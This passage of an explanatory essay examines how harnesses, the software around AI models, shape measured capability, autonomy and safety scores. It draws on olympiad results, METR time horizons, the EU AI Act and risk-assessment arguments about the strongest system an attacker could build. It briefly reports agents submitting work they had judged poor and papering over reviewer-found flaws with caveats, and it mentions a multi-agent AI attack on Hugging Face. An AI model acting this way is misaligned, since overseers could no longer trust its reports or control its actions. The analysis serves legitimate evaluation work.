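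A longer trace can remove this obstacle, as it did for the five cups. In another experiment, Gai and colleagues gave small models expressions with 20 arithmetic operations. A model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well on its own as with an outside checker. A model can therefore take over the work of a harness, but it may need more parameters or tokens.

### Olympiad mathematics from 2024 to 2026

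The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students, each worth seven points. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how Google DeepMind tried the 2024 problems on two specialised systems. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then searched for proofs that the Lean proof checker would accept, and kept training on variations of the contest problems as it searched. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together the systems solved four problems, scoring 28 points. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

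The formal language let the system check its own proofs. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that the reasoning of models trained on natural language had been hard to verify.

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Official judges reviewed its solutions, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. Willison noted that an experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score.

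Deep Think explores several solutions at once before settling on an answer, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*. Outsiders can't tell how much of this is done by software around the network, so they can't simply credit the success to a bare model. Google DeepMind (2025) also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about olympiad problems. Still, the result shows that an AI system could reach this standard without translators or a formal proof checker.

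That summer, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang achieved a similar result by building a verification loop around publicly available models. The loop prompted a model for a proof, had the same model look for errors, and sent the criticisms back for revision. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they chose the best of 32 attempts. Checking and revising greatly improved the results of public models, while the best private ones did not need a visible loop.

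| Function | DeepMind's 2024 systems | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Huang and Yang's loop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | People translated it | The model | The model |
| Looking for a proof | Search through formal steps | Several lines of reasoning at once | Repeated drafts |
| Checking the work | Formal proof software | The model | The same model, in separate calls |

By 2026, much smaller models could write olympiad proofs, including QED-Nano, which has only 4 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on solutions from a 685-billion-parameter model, then used reinforcement learning. When Gai and colleagues put their combining harness around it, they found no clear gain from any version with up to seven calls. Another version did help, but its layout implies 40 calls. They could not have trained the model to write that version's full record in one response, because the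 record would have been more than five times as long as the context window they considered. They used problems from QED-Nano's own training set, which may have left the harness less to improve.

Formal checkers are back in use for harder mathematics. The 2026 test of unsolved Erdős conjectures requires proofs in Lean. Experts could take months to check a long proof of an open conjecture by hand, whereas school problems come with known solutions and experienced judges.

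### Do harness effects shrink?

If models take over the work of the harness, the choice of harness should matter less over time. The June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues appears to show this for SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The second range mixes two models, since the 73.2% is Opus 4's score and the two higher scores are Opus 4.5's. The first range depends on one entry from June 2024, which may have used earlier versions of both the model and the harness. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a difference of 4.6 points, almost the same as the 4.4 points for the Opus models.

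A better test is to compare the same two harnesses across several models. The survey includes enough scores to do this for mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, and a version of SWE-agent with more tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
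| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

The gain in points from the richer harness falls by nearly half, mostly because stronger models leave fewer failures to fix. The richer harness removes about a fifth of the failures with each model. The scores are from public reports with different settings, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

Harness effects remain large on other tests. Guo and colleagues compared 20 models, each with results from at least three harnesses, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 20.8. Gaps were also large for newer models, including Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4 and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

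The work can also move from the weights into the harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 48.8% across four benchmarks without one. With the best of these harnesses, it beat the bare full-size GPT-5.4 on all four. The approach worked best when the builder could turn its reasoning into fixed steps. A company that wants a cheap model may therefore have good reason to keep a harness that a larger model doesn't need.

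### Redesigned harnesses and models trained to use them

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that better models have not eliminated harnesses. They cite Anthropic's Claude Code: as models improved, its developers redesigned the harness's components instead of removing them. Anthropic has also separated the harness from the model in its service for managed agents, because assumptions built into a harness soon become outdated. For example, a rule that helps a model that loses track of earlier work may hinder one that keeps good notes.

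Some parts of the harness disappear, though. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also list a case from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2. The agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, but it still needed software to run the remaining two tools.

Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. OpenAI says that it trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning and compaction. Such training does little to teach a model to write every plan in its visible replies, because its private reasoning remains available at the next step. A plain harness that discards this reasoning gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may match some models' training better than others'. OpenAI adds that this problem had lowered its scores on public benchmarks before ARC-AGI-3.

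A developer's harness is not always the best one for its model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 had its highest score in OpenAI's Codex, but Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest score, 58.0%, in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest, 59.4%, in Google's Gemini CLI. Some of the harnesses that did better may have been tuned to the benchmark. Even so, these results make it hard to blame every low score on an unfamiliar harness.

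In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues recommend training models to use many harnesses, so that skills such as recovering from errors carry over from one harness to another. Until developers do this, a fair comparison needs scores from both a model's usual harness and a plain one, both of which ARC Prize now provides.

### The skill moves and the tool stays

A model can absorb the skill of using a tool, but not the tool itself.

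| Aid | What training can put into the weights | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Knowing when a program would help and how to write it | The computer that runs the program |
| Notes | Choosing what to record and when to look it up | The file and the software that opens it |
| Proof checker | Writing formal proofs and spotting likely gaps | The program that accepts or rejects the proof |
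| Case library | Comparing a new case with similar ones | The records of the cases |

Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between procedures, which a model can internalize, and live access to the outside world, which it cannot. Their legal experiment shows the risk of confusing the two. By the end of training, the model cited a specific past case or example in 97.5% of the answers they sampled, although the prompt contained none. It had learned to argue from precedents without having the library that supplied them. The cases might come from its training or be made up, and a lawyer would have to look them up to find out.

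Checking has a similar limit. A model that reviews its own proof may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. An independent checker such as Lean doesn't share the model's weaknesses. A model can reduce mistakes by checking its own work, but it can't provide the guarantee that an independent checker does.

Training can sometimes replace a specialised harness, though the model still runs in a generic one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Harness-Zero, a method that trains a model in a specialised harness and then runs it in a generic one. The trained model kept over 80% of the behaviours that had appeared only with the specialised harness. It also performed better than the original model did with that harness.

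Training can also add knowledge that no harness had supplied. In *SIA* (2026), a study of systems that change both their harness and their weights, a model wrote fast programs for a particular graphics chip. After its weights changed, the model used designs it had never produced before, however good the harness was. Absorption is therefore only part of the reason later models need less help.

### "True of the models of its day"

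A later system's success without outside help does not by itself show that an earlier system could have managed without it. Gemini Deep Think won its gold medal without having the problems translated into a formal language, but it is a different system from AlphaProof, with different training. Its ability to read the problems is no evidence that AlphaProof could have read them in 2024, and the people who translated them for AlphaProof still deserve credit for that part of the result.

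Chain-of-thought prompting is different because the same weights failed without the prompt and succeeded with it. The prompt gave the model no answers to the test questions, so PaLM's success in 2022 was already good evidence about the model, before o1 existed. This is a case of elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and harness that bring out a model's best performance.

If a later model performs a function by itself, this refutes the claim that the function must always come from outside the model. For example, if a bare model reliably finds and corrects its mistakes, then doing so does not require a second system, even if every earlier model needed one. Searle's man who memorises the rule book raises a similar question about understanding, but a test can settle the question about performance.

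Sceptics often reply that their claim was true of the models of its day. This is a fair defence of a measurement, since no later model can change the fact that GPT-4 solved 35% of the Blocksworld problems. It is also fair when the claim named the models it covered, or when the sceptic said in advance what might change the result. Kambhampati and colleagues partly did so when they accepted that training on corrections could improve a model's criticism.

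The defence becomes an evasion when the original claim rested on a reason that also applies to later models. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that LLMs can't plan on their own because they spend equal time on each token, which is as true of DeepSeek-R1 as of GPT-4. R1's success at planning therefore shows that the argument was wrong from the start, even though its conclusion fitted the models of 2024 fairly well.

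The same standard applies to enthusiasts. Someone who said in 2023 that GPT-4 could reliably check its own plans was wrong, and the success of a 2026 model doesn't change that.

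## Acting without human help, and the unit that matters for risk

Sceptics say AI cannot act autonomously, meaning without human help. This combines at least four claims, and a short program that repeatedly calls a model is enough to refute some of them.

| Claim | What a simple loop changes | What still depends on the model or on people |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot start without a prompt | A timer or an incoming email can trigger the first call | Someone has to set up the trigger |
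| It cannot continue for long | The loop calls the model again after each step | The model may stop too early or forget its instructions |
| It cannot recover from errors | The loop shows the model the error message | The model has to find the cause, and some errors produce no message |
| It cannot set its own goals | Very little | The model has to judge what is worth doing |

A bare model produces nothing until a program sends it an input, so it cannot start by itself. But a scheduler that sends the same prompt every morning can start it without further human help. A bare model also stops when it finishes its message or fills its context window. A loop with compaction can keep it working for days, although whether the extra time helps depends on the model.

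The design of the loop affects how well a system recovers from errors. Starace found that, on the harder GAIA questions, harnesses with a separate planning step recovered from mistakes during a run more often than a simple loop did.

The claim about goals covers both whether a model can choose goals and whether it would choose them well. A coding agent told to fix a bug chooses many smaller goals for itself, such as finding out which test fails. A loop could also prompt a model to pick any project and begin, and the model would pick one. Whether it would choose well is an open question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

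OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. The sceptical claim about goals is therefore still largely right about how developers use current systems, but that doesn't prove it will hold for future ones.

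### What a time horizon measures

METR publishes the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an agent attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

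where t is the human time and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent could run for a week on work that a person would finish in an hour.

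An agent with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons are scores for systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced them, defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, within token and time limits. The agent acts without human help only during these runs, since people have already worked on the harness.

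Some models don't fit the harness. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models. One reason was that some old models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the way the harness calls tools.

In May 2026, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

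Shorter horizons also need careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

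### METR's harnesses against commercial ones

METR mostly uses two general harnesses of its own, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one instance of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate those proposals. Some readers suspected that these harnesses made models look weaker than they are, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

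METR (2026) tested this in February by remeasuring two models' horizons with their developers' harnesses. It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the horizons for each one.

| Model | METR's harness | Developer's harness | Samples in which the developer's harness did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
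| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The result for Opus 4.5 is virtually a tie. GPT-5 did better with Triframe in most samples, but neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate.

METR lists several weaknesses in the comparison. Its software for running the commercial harnesses was "rough around the edges", and GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex, might have done better than GPT-5. Both harnesses are also designed mostly for people who check in while the agent works. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering to do more if the user wanted, but these runs had no user to reply.

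These results are good evidence that METR did not greatly underestimate the two models by leaving out a popular product. They don't rule out a much better harness, and both models are now about a year old. Opus 4.5 also showed a weakness that a loop doesn't remove. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

### How much help agents need in real work

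OpenAI's September report suggests less autonomy than METR's chart does. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks measures how well the AI and the people helping it perform together.

The figure doesn't show that every intervention was necessary, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded alone. A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents succeed on their own.

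| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves models to users.

Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The gap is certainly large, since OpenAI's agents of October 2026 succeeded on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, roughly the level METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025.

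But the two sources measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, while a researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations and an unfamiliar codebase. METR acknowledges this, and found in other work that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result. Naam is right to object to forecasts that treat the chart as a measure of ordinary work. But the chart is not wrong about the tasks it covers, and OpenAI's own figures for the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

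### Six days without a supervisor

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to full autonomy. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data in tables has changed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results.

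They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to hit an error they could not get past.

The agents failed because of poor judgement. They began with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Another instance of the model reviewed the drafts across fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

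The loop kept the agents working for days and let them recover from technical errors, but it did not make them abandon a bad approach, even though their own reviewer had found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. A better harness might have forced a fresh start after several rejections. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

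People intervened three times, to patch a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this supplied research ideas, so the result is fair evidence of what the systems could do alone. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only two questions and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

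### The strongest system someone could build

For a user, the relevant unit is the product on the screen. For someone assessing danger, it may be a system that nobody has built yet. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People other than the developer can put a model into a new harness, through paid access or with a copy of the weights.
2. Building a harness costs far less than training a model.
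3. The harm that people can do with a model depends on what the resulting system can do.
4. A safety assessment should therefore estimate the strongest system that someone could realistically build around the model.

If the argument is right, the weakness of a bare model is little reassurance about risk. A model that cannot find a software flaw in one answer might find it when given a command line and a thousand attempts.

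*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for the second step. It estimated how much more training computation developers would have needed to get the same improvement as they got from methods such as better prompts, tools, harnesses and ways of choosing among answers. If a method raises a score as much as five times the training computation would, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the methods had gains above 5 on the benchmarks that suited them, and some had gains above 20. Methods that required extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

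These gains came from different tests and models, so multiplying them would exaggerate what a combined system could do. Later models also have some of the methods built in. Still, changes outside the weights can produce large gains. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with a lot.

Evaluators accept the argument in part. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting harnesses for two of the models in its original study, spent less on the others, and treats its horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step partly because of this estimate and partly because there were no critical changes in the model's architecture, training or affordances (what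 it can access and do). OpenAI had to approve METR's published account.

The strongest system may also contain more than one agent. METR's August 2026 account of that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, describes many instances of OpenAI's agents acting together. A test of a single instance would not measure what such a group can do.

### Where to draw the edge

One objection is that the set of possible harnesses has no clear boundary. Someone could write a harness that contains an entire cyberattack as an ordinary program and calls the model only to print "finished". The system would be dangerous, but the model would contribute nothing to the danger. Evaluators also can't test every harness, so no one could ever satisfy a rule that required proof about the strongest one.

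Evaluators can deal with this by specifying the builder instead of the harness. They might compare what five engineers could do in three months for $100,000 with the model and without it. The comparison excludes the prewritten attack, because the team would have it either way. The numbers are still a matter of judgement, and a new public tool can quickly make them out of date, so an assessment needs a margin of safety and should be revised when the available tools change.

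METR's comparison suggests that the margin can be modest on some tasks, since neither Claude Code nor Codex measurably outperformed the general harness it was compared with. But GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3, so the margin can't be assumed to be modest on every task.

Critics also object that a system that needs skilled people poses a different danger from one that does not. If an expert has to correct an agent every hour, the number of experts limits how many agents can run, and an expert can stop the work by refusing to help. If a system needs no human help, anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of it. A high score from experts working with a model should therefore not count as evidence that the model could do the same alone.

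This is a good reason to report the two kinds of system separately, but it doesn't make the assisted kind harmless. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct the work.

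### Model and system in European law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. Its recitals, the explanatory part of the law, state that a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not one on its own. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

| | General-purpose AI model | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the law means | A model that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, with some degree of autonomy |
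| What triggers the strictest duties | Capabilities that could cause "systemic risk" | The intended use, such as ranking job applicants |
| Who has these duties | Mainly the model's provider | Mainly the system's provider, and partly the organisation using it |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold concerns only the weights, so changing the harness doesn't affect whether a model meets it. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company that doubles a model's success rate with a better harness uses no training computation, so it doesn't meet this threshold either.

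But the law also covers sources of risk beyond the bare model. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and the criteria listed in an annex include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools, which are properties of a model in use. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law, developers should go further and match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve. European law thus puts the duty on the model's provider but partly adopts the strongest-system argument for judging the danger.

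### Safety scores and their test conditions

Besides testing what a model can do, developers test whether it behaves safely, and a harness could change that too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three harnesses, scoring over 60,000 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

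On average, a ReAct loop and a multi-agent harness each lowered measured safety by only 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" harness, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate instances and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. That average includes opposite effects on different models, since map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

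The models did not necessarily become less safe. When the harness split a multiple-choice question, it usually lost the answer options, so the instances that received the parts were answering a different kind of question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could alone change a score by about 5 to 20 points. Part of a harness's apparent effect on safety may therefore come from the change in question format. Either way, a score for the bare model does not establish how safe an agent built on it will be. The study didn't test whether agents with real tools do dangerous things, so it can't show how harnesses affect the most serious risks.

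Developers report their test conditions in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to Gringras, scores on safety benchmarks like these come from direct calls to the model, without a harness. Tests of dangerous abilities are usually run differently. In its February 2025 card for the deep research agent, OpenAI calls such results a lower bound and warns that other prompts, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more. For Claude Opus 4, released that May, Anthropic also tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

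One card can therefore contain results for several different units. A low rate of harmful answers may describe the bare model with its safety training, while a hacking score may describe a version without that training, run in a harness with tools. Combining these results to call "the model" safe or dangerous would confuse models with systems.
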